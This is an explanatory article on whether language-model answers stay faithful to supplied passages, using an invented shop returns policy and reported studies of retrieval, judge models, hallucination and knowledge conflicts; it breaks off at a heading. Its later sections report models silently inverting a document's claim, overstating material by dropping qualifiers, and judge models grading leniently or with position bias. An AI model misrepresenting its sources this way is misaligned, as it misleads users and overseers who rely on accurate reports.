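# Faithfulness of language model answers to supplied evidence when passages conflict or contain exceptions

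## How a language model answers from supplied passages

People often give a language model a question along with documents that should answer it, such as a company's policies, a set of medical guidelines, or the top pages from a web search. The answer is faithful if it contains what those passages together support and nothing more. This standard is easy to apply when there is one clear passage. It is harder to apply when two passages give different answers to the same question, as search results fairly often do, or when one passage states a general rule and another makes exceptions to it.

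A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of a word) is to come next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of internal numbers, until the model predicts a huge collection of text well.

### Learned knowledge and the text in the input

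A language model learns facts during training. Given the words "The capital of Hungary is", it will probably continue with "Budapest", even if nobody has supplied a document about Hungary. Researchers also call this learned knowledge parametric knowledge, because the model's weights are its parameters. The model can also use information from its input. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes, with slight oversimplification by its own account, information from training as stored in the weights and information from a given input as stored in the activations, the temporary values the model computes while it processes that input.

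Memorised facts and supplied passages both feed the same prediction of the next token, and the finished sentence doesn't show which one it came from. A crude test is to give the model a prompt that contradicts a memorised fact, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on prompts of this form, from the GPT-2 series of 2019 to the recent Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, and read at most ten tokens of each reply, which left no room for reasoning. Larger models leaned more towards the memorised capital. But changing the wording of the question could shift a single model's preference by tens of percentage points, so it isn't safe to say in general that a particular model follows its context. *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) distinguishes this kind of conflict from inter-context conflict,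 in which the supplied passages contradict each other.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

A user can paste in passages by hand. With a large collection, a program has to choose them, and retrieval-augmented generation is the name for a system that searches a collection for passages and gives them to the model with the question. The name goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words. One neural network turned each piece into a vector (a list of numbers), another did the same for the question, and the system kept the few pieces, usually five or ten, whose vectors best matched the question's. A small language model called BART then read the question joined to one piece at a time. For a question x, retrieved pieces z and an answer y, one version of the system computed

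p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the retrieved pieces. Each piece yields its own probability for the answer, and pieces that match the question better count for more. In this design BART never read two passages side by side. Had one piece given a return period of 30 days and another 14, the better-matched piece would simply have carried more weight, and there was no step at which the model could apply an exception from one piece to a rule in another.

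Systems now usually place all the chosen passages in the input together. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses M(q) for the answer a model M gives from the question q alone, and M(q, C) for the answer it gives from the question and a set of retrieved passages C, so the two can be compared.

Passage selection has also become more elaborate. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe the pipeline they provided for a public evaluation run with the US standards institute NIST. One search method matches weighted terms, another compares vectors that represent meaning, and each returns 1,000 candidates. A formula merges the two rankings, a language model reorders the merged list, and the pipeline keeps the top 100 passages. The collection it searches holds about 113.5 million passages. *Support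 Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports that these were made by sliding a ten-sentence window along each document, five sentences at a time.

All these steps rank passages by relevance to the question, without checking whether the passages agree. Two pages that give different return periods are both highly relevant to a question about the return period, so both are likely to reach the model.

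Cutting documents into pieces can make them appear to contradict each other. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955, among others. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history, so the researchers switched to longer extracts.

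A model that answers from retrieved passages still uses what it learned in training. In the 2020 experiments, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved piece contained the correct answer. A system that could only copy from the pieces would have scored zero. The model can draw on both sources within a single phrase. When it wrote a quiz clue that named Hemingway's novels, one retrieved piece strongly influenced the start of each title but not the rest, and BART could finish *The Sun Also Rises* without any passage. Learned knowledge can make an answer more factually accurate, meaning that it agrees with the world, but it also puts faithfulness at risk because the model may add something that the passages do not support.

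### A shop's returns policy

Suppose that a shop's customers can put questions to an assistant built on a language model, and that the search returns four passages:

- **P1.** Customers may return any item within 30 days for a refund.
- **P2.** Customers may not return earphones that they have opened.
- **P3.** Customers may return faulty items whether or not they have opened them.
- **P4.** (from an undated help page) We accept returns only within 14 days.

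Three customers write in.

1. *Can I return an unopened kettle on day 20?* The passages do not settle it: P1 allows the return, P4 rules it out, and nothing shows which of them is in force.
2. *Can I return opened earphones that work, on day 10?* No, because P2 makes an exception to the general rule in P1.
3. *Can I return opened earphones that are faulty, on day 10?* Yes, because P3 makes an exception to P2, and day 10 falls inside both time limits, so the disagreement between P1 and P4 does not matter.

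The shop is invented, so no model has learned anything about it. But a model will have learned a good deal about shops in general, for instance that many refuse to take back opened earphones for hygiene reasons and that the law often protects buyers of faulty goods. It could therefore answer the second and third questions correctly without using P2 or P3. On the kettle question, the same background knowledge could lead it to choose whichever period is more common among shops.

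### Support, contradiction and irrelevance

To check an answer against passages, graders first split it into claims, which are statements they can check one at a time. A passage can support a claim, contradict it or be irrelevant to it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) applies these labels separately to each pairing of a claim with a passage. If the assistant answered yes to all three customers, the labels would be as follows.

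| Claim | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer may return the unopened kettle on day 20 | support | irrelevant | irrelevant | contradict |
| The customer may return the opened, working earphones on day 10 | support | contradict | irrelevant | support |
| The customer may return the opened, faulty earphones on day 10 | support | contradict | support | support |

(P4 counts as support in the lower rows on the ordinary reading, that the shop does accept returns made within the 14 days. A strict reader might call it irrelevant.)

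Every row contains both support and contradiction, yet the right answers to the three questions are "unsettled", "no" and "yes". The labels are correct, but each describes only one passage and one claim, so they cannot show that P2 is an exception to P1 while P4 conflicts with it. Someone has to read the passages together to see that difference.

Even a single label can be hard to assign. *FEVER*, a collection of 185,445 claims that human annotators checked against Wikipedia, popularized the division into supported, refuted and "not enough info". A sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer seems to refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", but people can hold two citizenships, so Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) advised annotators to choose "not enough info" unless the evidence was more explicit. Similarly, a notice that the shop exchanges items within 60 days would not contradict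 P1, since an exchange is not a refund. A passage may also concern a different thing with the same name, such as a planet when the claim is about a chemical element. The grading instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) treat such a passage as irrelevant.

Grading schemes also differ in how they treat claims that are only partly supported. For example, P1 supports only the first half of "the shop refunds kettles within 30 days and pays the postage". Liu and colleagues count partial support as support, because they want to reward answers that mention exceptions. Under the instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a claim is supported only if there is evidence for all of it, and refuted if any part is refuted. The TREC evaluation uses full, partial and no support, with no label for contradiction, so P4 would get the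 same grade against the kettle claim as a passage about opening hours. Scores from different schemes are therefore not interchangeable, even when their labels are similar.

### Judge models

The number of labels needed is the number of claims times the number of passages, which soon becomes too many for human graders. Researchers therefore give much of the work to a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers against stated criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) gives the usual reasons, that judges are cheaper and faster than people. In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives one statement, one passage and the definitions of the labels, and returns a label. In their prompt, Thakur and colleagues warn the judge that fluent text can hide small inaccuracies, and suggest putting "according to the citation" before the statement and checking whether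 the statement still holds.

The judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which had to give its label without an explanation. It matched the human label in 56% of cases when the humans worked from scratch and in 72% when they started from the model's label, though seeing that label first may well have raised the agreement. GPT-4o was also more lenient than the humans. Among 6,742 pairs, it found no support in 1,211, while the humans found none in 2,338. The human labels were imperfect too, since another person who re-examined 537 pairs agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human graders.

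Newer judges do better on some tasks. Liu and colleagues used Gemini-3.5-Flash in 2026 to decide whether a claim had both supporting and contradicting passages, and it was correct in 93% of 2,293 cases. Those cases came from disputed opinions, ambiguous questions and planted falsehoods, but not from rules with exceptions.

A broader test in March and April 2026 covered 21 judges, some of them models trained to reason before answering. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

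κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance alone would produce. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. (Part of the gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.) On questions with objectively correct answers, which are closer to checking support, kappa ran from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of judge clearly matters. Steadiness is no guarantee: Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs, yet favoured answers in one position over the other. That particular bias cannot arise when a judge sees a single claim and a single passage, but a consistent judge can be consistently wrong there too. Lee and colleagues graded their own 2025 experiments on contradictory passages by hand,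 because they considered judge models too unreliable for the task.

### Chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Some models produce it because the prompt asks for it, others because their developers trained them to. It can change the answer because the model computes each token from the text before it, including what it has already written. For the faulty earphones, a model might write that P1 allows returns, that P2 excludes opened earphones, that P3 makes an exception for faulty items, and that day 10 is within both time limits. It can then use these written steps to reach its final "yes". A model that must answer immediately doesn't have them, so a result found with chain-of-thought may not hold without it, and vice versa.

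In some systems, reasoning and retrieval alternate. Fan and colleagues describe a loop in which the model reasons, writes a search query, receives passages, and reasons again, then answers when it has enough information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such system, Search-R1, which is trained with rewards for correct answers and thereby learns when to search. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) allows up to four searches per question, each returning three passages. Because the passages arrive in batches, the model might receive P4 only after it has concluded from P1 that a refund is due.

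Many researchers also call a model's chain-of-thought "faithful" when it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the word this way for the rationales that judge models write. Faithfulness in this sense is separate from whether an answer keeps to its passages. "Yes, you can return the faulty earphones" follows from P1, P2 and P3 even if the model's account of how it reached that answer is false.

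## Faithfulness, factual accuracy and fluency as separate properties

Fluency, factual accuracy and faithfulness each need a different check. A grader can judge fluency from the answer alone, but has to compare the answer with the world to judge factual accuracy, and with the question and the supplied passages to judge faithfulness. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) includes the same division in a form that researchers use to describe their experiments. In one item, they record whether evaluators judge a text in its own right, relative to the system's input, or relative to something outside the system, such as a source of real-world knowledge.

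### Definitions

An answer is fluent if its sentences are well formed and read naturally, regardless of the question or the supplied passages. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) gives a typical definition, under which sentences should be grammatical, avoid repetition, follow common usage and have clear meanings. An answer is factually accurate if every claim in it is true, regardless of what the passages contain. It is faithful if it answers the question with what the passages together support, and nothing more.

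C warrants a claim if a careful reader with only C to go on would accept it. The reader may combine passages and do simple arithmetic, but may not fill gaps from general knowledge of shops or medicine. Under this definition, C must warrant every claim in the answer, and the answer must not omit anything in C that would change the reply to q. Most disagreement about faithfulness concerns the second requirement.

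### Attribution to identified sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) gives annotators a test for support. A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a source text P with it and a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s".

The statement has to make sense by itself before the annotator tests it against a passage. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "25 years old". The annotator expands this to a full sentence that names Harrison and the album, then tests that sentence. It passes if the passage gives his date of birth and the album's release date, even though the number 25 does not appear there. The test does not measure fluency or the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures.

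"According to the shop's pages, customers cannot return opened earphones that work" passes the "according to" test, but "According to the shop's pages, the customer can return the kettle on day 20" fails because anyone who had read P4 would object. The kettle statement would pass if P1 were the only passage considered. The formal definition lets the system choose P, so a system could attach only the passage that suits its answer. The test therefore works for faithfulness only if P is the whole set of supplied passages.

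The annotators judged whether they could understand an answer before they saw its source. In one experiment they read 200 answers from a small version of T5, an early language model that wrote no reasoning. They could interpret only 43% of the answers, but 83% of those were attributable to the source. The answers therefore failed on interpretability much more often than on attribution. Interpretability is not quite the same as fluency, since a fluent sentence with an unclear "he" also counts as uninterpretable.

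### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The present use of "faithful" comes largely from research on summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four neural systems and by the BBC's own journalists. Three annotators checked each summary against its article, and any text that the article did not support counted as a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, while an extrinsic one adds material that the article does not contain. If the shop's assistant said that customers may return earphones only after opening them, that would be an intrinsic hallucination, because it misrepresents P2 and P3. A promise of free postage would be an extrinsic one.

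Text with either label can still be true. One journalist's summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, but the article never gave the year. When such unsupported details count as hallucinations, 77% of the journalists' summaries contained one, compared with 73% to 79% for the four systems. The journalists had written their summaries as introductions to the articles, so the summaries often included facts that the rest of the article left out.

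The annotators then checked the systems' unfaithful summaries against outside sources such as Wikipedia. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. Over 90% of its hallucinations were false. These systems are outdated and none reasoned before writing, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The study is still useful because it measured faithfulness and truth separately on the same texts.

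Later writers often define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), "intrinsic" came to mean that a statement contradicts the source, and "extrinsic" that it can't be verified from the source. For a claim that no passage supports, these later meanings correspond roughly to the labels "contradict" and "irrelevant".

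*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives recent figures for both kinds. It checked claims in the generated summaries that accompany Google's search results, which are summaries that show no reasoning, against the pages they cite. No cited page addressed 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. Some of the unsupported claims were probably true. Weather pages, for instance, had changed before the researchers saved them. The researchers also did not collect pages of user-generated content. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the total would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

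### Each property without the others

Suppose P4 is an old page that someone forgot to delete, so the 30-day period is in force. Suppose also that the shop has stopped enforcing P2 and now takes back opened earphones, but nobody has updated that page. The assistant sees only the four passages.

| Question | Answer | Fluent | Faithful | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened, working earphones, day 10 | "No. The shop does not take back working earphones once you have opened them." | yes | yes | no |
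| Unopened kettle, day 20 | "Yes, you have 30 days to return it." | yes | no | yes |
| Unopened kettle, day 20 | "No, the shop never takes back kettles." | yes | no | no |
| Opened, faulty earphones, day 10 | "Is yes, return can, because faulty the earphones, also day 10 is inside." | no | yes | yes |

The first answer is faithful but false because the page is false. The second happens to be true but is unfaithful, because the passages do not show which period applies. Garbling the wording of the first three answers and repairing the fourth would produce the four combinations not in the table, so all eight are possible. However, a text too garbled to interpret makes no claims that could be faithful or accurate.

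Tests of real models also separate faithfulness from factual accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests of 15 models, one of keeping to a supplied document and one of answering difficult factual questions from learned knowledge. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can both reason before they answer, ranked very differently on the two tests. o3 came fourth on learned knowledge, with 57.1%, and fourteenth on keeping to the document, with 36.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash came ninth on learned knowledge, with 30.7%, and second on keeping to the document, with 69.9%. The tests use different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable.

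Nearly all current models write fluently, so fluency has become a poor guide to whether an answer is faithful or accurate. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations of dialogue systems now use fluency much less as a criterion, probably for this reason. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of public-health questions, the medium and large models passed for clarity and completeness about 88% to 97% of the time, while the best pass rate for faithfulness was 64%. That gap probably overstates the problem, because the judge model also failed answers for including guidance that the passages supported but the question did not call for.

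### Does silence count as faithful?

If faithfulness required only that every claim have support, an empty answer would be perfectly faithful, since it contains no claims. So would an answer that copied the first sentence of a passage regardless of the question. Maynez and colleagues pointed out that such copying would score well on automatic measures of whether a document implies its summary. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) deals with this problem by disqualifying answers that do not properly address the request, however well the document supports them. One of its examples is an answer that says only that a company faced challenges in the third quarter that affected its revenue.

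On the fuller definition, whether silence is faithful depends on what the passages warrant. If a customer asks about gift wrapping, the four passages warrant no answer, so the assistant may say that the policy doesn't cover it, or say nothing about it. If a customer asks about opened earphones that work, the passages warrant a definite answer, and silence withholds it. "I can't tell from the policy" is worse than silence here, because it is a false claim about the passages. A bare "I don't know" also falls short on the kettle question, because the passages warrant saying that two pages give different periods.

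Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, applied this standard to three-part questions where the supplied material covered only some of the parts. Under the rubric, silence, a referral elsewhere or "I don't know" is acceptable for a part the material doesn't cover, but an error for a part it does.

Common scoring tools do not distinguish refusals from unsupported claims. RAGAS, a widely used evaluation library, scores faithfulness as the share of an answer's statements that the passages support. When Mohammadi ran it on 20 responses, it treated "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement and gave none of the responses full marks, not even the five he had judged free of unsupported claims. *MAM-AI* (2026), an evaluation of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used a judge model that also counted refusals as faithfulness failures. A new prompt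 cut such refusals by Google's Gemma 4 from 27 to 7, but answers with unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. A midwife would much rather receive a refusal than an invented dose, yet the combined count rose only from 55 to 62.

### Leaving out an exception

Suppose the customer with opened earphones that work asks about returning them on day 10 and is told, "Day 10 is within the time that the shop allows for returns." This sentence is true. P1 and P4 both support it, and no passage contradicts it, because P2 doesn't address time limits. But any customer would take it as a yes, and the passages together warrant a no.

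Checking each sentence against the passages cannot catch this error, because the passages do support the sentence. The error is giving that sentence as the whole answer to this question. Support for every sentence is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. An answer has to be judged against all the passages together, because one passage can change what follows from another.

Summaries made entirely of copied text show the same effect. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, collected 1,600 such summaries of news articles from 16 older systems. The systems could not invent facts because they only copied text, but human annotators found a problem in 30% of the summaries. One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, that they leave their rubbish behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team planned a clean-up. A summary left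 out the sentence about rubbish, so the team seemed to be going because climbers fail to reach the top. Most of the problems were milder, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to. In 4.9% of the summaries, the selected text misled readers even though its sentences referred and connected to one another correctly.

Language models make a related mistake when they drop qualifiers. In November 2026 Mohammadi told Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the supplied material, without asking them to reason first. The models rarely added new facts, and most of the remaining errors overstated the material, such as turning "Many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". Dropping "many" or "most" hides exceptions just as leaving out P3 would. It is unclear how common the error is, because the measured rates depend heavily on the judge. Haiku, judging its own answers as well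 as Llama's, flagged an added or strengthened claim in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 17% and 19%.

Judges that check only for support miss omissions almost completely. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered a fact in clinical notes and measured how often a judge model scored the flawed note below the intact one. Guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs, all tested on a GPT-family model that could not reason first, scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The simplest design, which asked for a yes or no on faithfulness alone, scored 0.50 on omissions. Asking about completeness as well helped only a little. Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves the judge no text to check.

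Every answer leaves something out, so an omission counts as unfaithful only if it is material, meaning that it would change the reply to the question. P3 is material when a customer asks only "Can I return opened earphones?", because the reply depends on whether the earphones are faulty. The assistant can leave P3 out for a customer whose opened earphones work.

Graders still have to decide what is material, which is hard without a specific question to judge it against. When two frontier models graded the importance of details in medical consultations without guidance, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.18. Two graders with a written rubric reached 0.66, though the pair of models and the set of details had also changed. Given a specific question, a grader can ask whether the missing passage would change the answer.

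### Truth and the supplied page

A customer with opened earphones wants to know whether the shop will take them back. If the shop's policy page is out of date, an answer faithful to it will mislead the customer. One could argue from this that faithfulness is just obedience to a document, and that a model that knows the page is wrong should give the correct answer instead.

Part of this dispute is about which standard applies. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* gives a hypothetical example in which a model receives a passage listing Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Summarization researchers would probably call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while general question-answering researchers would accept it as true. Whether the reply counts as a hallucination depends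 on what is used as the reference and which source takes priority when sources disagree, so evaluators have to decide both in advance.

For some tasks, the answer should clearly follow the document. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that extracts information from clinical notes. The system should record the symptoms a patient reports even when they conflict with medical knowledge, because the doctor needs to know what the patient reported.

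The returns desk is less clear-cut, since the customer does want the truth. But a silent correction gives the customer no way to check the answer. Suppose the assistant replies "yes" and links to the policy page, where the customer finds a rule against returning opened earphones. The customer cannot tell whether the assistant corrected an outdated page or misread a current one. A better reply would be "The policy page rules this out, but the shop may have changed its policy, so I'd ask before sending them back." The customer can check the first part against the page and treat the rest as the assistant's own suggestion.

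Zahraei and colleagues accept replies of this kind. They define faithfulness as following the input or stating openly where the output departs from it, and they allow a faithful report with a separate disclaimer. Mohammadi's rubric is stricter and counts any added claim about the subject as unfaithful, even if it is true or hedged. The stricter rule suits an operator who has told the model to use only the supplied material. Elsewhere the looser rule seems better, provided the answer clearly separates its additions from the passages' content.

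Faithfulness alone does not make an answer correct. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of legal research tools, points out that computer scientists call an answer grounded if it keeps to the documents supplied, even if those documents are irrelevant or wrong. A lawyer needs the law that governs the case, so the study labels an answer "misgrounded" if it relies on a case from the wrong jurisdiction, however accurately it reports that case. A faithful answer will also be accurate if every supplied passage is true and no relevant passage is missing. When a faithful answer is false, the passages or the search that selected them need correcting, rather than the model.

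### Errors sorted by standard

In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) sort errors by the standard a grader uses to judge the answer. The first three columns below follow their table, and the last adds examples from the shop.

| Error type | Standard | Is the needed evidence in the input? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality error | World knowledge | Not required | The assistant refuses a return that the shop would in fact accept |
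| Faithfulness error | Supplied input | Yes | The assistant has P2 but allows the return of opened, working earphones |
| Knowledge conflict | Input versus learned knowledge | Yes, and it contradicts what the model learned | The page allows the return of opened earphones, but the assistant refuses because most shops do |
| Missing local definition | The full source document only | No | The assistant allows the return of an opened headset because it has not seen a page that defines "earphones" to include headsets |

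The categories can overlap. In the third row, the assistant has also made a faithfulness error and, if the page is right, a factuality error.

The last row describes the case Wu and Xiao study in their own experiments, where an answer agrees with every passage the model received but is wrong under the full document. A missing exception has the same effect. If the search had returned P1, P2 and P4 but not P3, the assistant would have told the customer with faulty earphones that a return was impossible. That answer would be faithful to the supplied passages, so a grader with only those passages would pass it, but a grader with the shop's complete policy would not. Anyone reporting a faithfulness score therefore needs to state which texts the grader used.

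The scheme has no row for supplied passages that conflict, as P1 and P4 do about the kettle. When passages conflict, the "supplied input" does not provide a single standard for judging an answer until someone decides how to treat the conflict.

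## When passages go against learned knowledge, safety training or the user

When all the supplied passages agree, it is clear what a faithful answer should contain, so researchers can test whether a model still follows the passages when something else favours a different answer. This could be a fact learned in training, a habit of not repeating harmful claims, or a user who insists that the passages are wrong. Many of these tests use passages that researchers have deliberately made false. The model cannot be both faithful to such a passage and accurate, so its answer shows which influence was stronger.

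### Replacing the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made such passages automatically, using a method now known as entity substitution. A program takes a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer. If the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, the program replaces every mention of it in the passage with another entity, usually of the same type. For example, one passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and the altered version replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". Given the altered passage and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

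One could do the same to the shop's policy by changing "earphones" to "kettles" in P2. If a customer then asked which opened goods the shop won't take back, and the assistant replied "earphones", the answer would have come from what the model learned about other shops.

Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. They then computed a memorization ratio:

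M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute. A model that gives the original 20% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time has a ratio of 0.29. The remaining 30% of replies, which give some third answer, do not enter the ratio, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the model follows the passage.

The main tests used T5, which answered without reasoning. A version trained on a standard set of general questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A version trained on questions about news articles gave the original answer in up to 75%. Larger versions relied more on memory. These figures are now out of date, and even then, training on altered passages nearly eliminated the reliance on memory.

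The method is still in use, though newer models have replaced those it was first tested on. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) calls it the most popular way to test conflicts with learned knowledge, but also cites evidence that swapping names can spoil a passage's grammar and so lower scores. In the 2021 study, human graders judged that a same-type substitute fitted its sentence in 84% of examples, compared with 98% for the original answers. A swap also leaves other clues in place. For example, a passage about April 1917 still points to Germany after the name is replaced, and a careful reader might well suspect a misprint.

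### FaithEval

FaithEval, which Ming and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, added two other situations to the test. It contains 4,992 pairs of a question and a context, according to *aiXamine* (2025), divided into three tasks:

- In the counterfactual task, the context contradicts common sense or world knowledge, and the model should follow it anyway. A shop example would be a policy page which states that a week has ten days, with a question about when a one-week return period ends.
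- In the unanswerable task, the context is relevant but lacks the detail needed, and the model should reply "unknown". The question about gift wrapping is of this kind.
- In the inconsistent task, different documents support different answers, as P1 and P4 do for the kettle, and the model should report the conflict.

*Thomson* (2026), which uses the last two tasks to test a model for legal work among other things, gives an example of an unanswerable question. The context has figures for people who drove to work alone in 2009, but figures for carpooling only from 2015, and the question is which group was larger in 2009. Most people could guess, and would probably be right, but the guess would be unfaithful because the context has no carpooling figure for 2009.

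*HalluLens* (2025) summarises the original results as showing that models struggled particularly with the counterfactual task, where they often reverted to common sense. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, so the finding is a poor guide to current ones.

A model that always replied "unknown" would get full marks on the unanswerable task. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by asking each question twice. The model has to answer when the context contains the key information and abstain when it doesn't. If it also gives the correct answer without that information, it may have been using learned knowledge both times.

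### Medical trials with altered treatments

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues applied substitution to medical evidence. They started with 203 questions about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Each question comes with an average of about two reports of real clinical trials, which experts had used to answer it. GPT-5-mini then replaced the treatment, in both the question and the reports, with a made-up word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medicine such as insulin, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 items.

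The test covered nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. They could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". The prompts led them to reason before answering, but the results were not meaningfully different without reasoning.

When the models saw only the question, they were more likely to choose "uncertain" for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Once they had the trial reports, they answered much as they did for the original drug, whether the replacement was blirbex or heroin, and none refused. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, no model's average rate of "uncertain" was as much as 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

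The written reasoning rarely contained objections either. For toxic substances, up to 80% of outputs showed no sign that anything was odd. One model's reasoning went straight to subtracting the standard group's result from the "ladder" group's. Another's suggested that "SIM card" might mean some flat, possibly absorbable material. In a case study, Mo and colleagues also tracked how Qwen2.5-7B represented the word "toaster" internally. After about six mentions in the altered reports, a classifier labelled the word as a treatment rather than a household object. That did not happen when they scattered "toaster" through random sentences from medical trials. This result covers only one word in one model, but it is consistent with the others.

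Most of these answers are faithful by the definition used so far, because the trial reports support them, but they lack a warning. Mo and colleagues argue that a doctor would question such evidence, which the models almost never did. They do not argue that a model should always override it. Their counts may miss some warnings, because a second model converted free-form replies to the same four labels. A reply such as "lower, but nobody should take mustard gas" would become "lower".

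It is also debatable how foolish the models were. The altered reports still describe patients, doses and comparison groups in the usual way, so a model could reasonably take "ladder" to be a strange name for an ordinary drug. Doing so doesn't imply that it would recommend an actual ladder to a patient.

### FaithConflict and the FaithGap

In an October 2026 study, Zahraei and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem. Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair are identical except for one claim, which both present as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions. The claim in the "confirming" document agrees with what models have learned (for example, that the Earth orbits the Sun), and the claim in the "opposing" document contradicts it (that the Sun orbits the Earth).

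The claims in 386 pairs concern misinformation about health or science, or stereotypes about groups of people. Another 248 pairs cover plain facts and mathematics. The remaining 306 cover contested matters in history, politics and science, on which a model is less likely to have learned a firm answer.

Each model had to summarise each document in one sentence. A judge model counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. Everything else was a failure, including a softened claim, an added correction and a refusal. The main measure is the difference between two rates:

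FaithGap = FaithRate(confirming) − FaithRate(opposing)

A gap of zero means the model reports claims equally well whether or not they match what it has learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 99.0% of the confirming documents faithfully and 66.7% of the opposing ones, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. This was the largest gap among 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models) answering without reasoning. The smallest was 3.8, for a version of the open model Tulu-3 8B trained without safety examples. Gaps were close to zero on contested matters, but averaged 16.8 points on facts and mathematics and 30.7 on misinformation and stereotypes. Larger models generally had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion.

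In the most serious failure, which Zahraei and colleagues call silent inversion, the summary attributes the opposite of the document's claim to the document itself. One document reported that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. The prompt told GPT-4o to report only what the document stated, but GPT-4o summarised it as a study that found consistent evidence against this claim. The summary is closer to the truth about radiation, but it misrepresents the document, and the reader has no way to notice. The equivalent at the shop would be an assistant that read P2 and then wrote, "Our policy lets you return opened earphones."

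#### Growth during training

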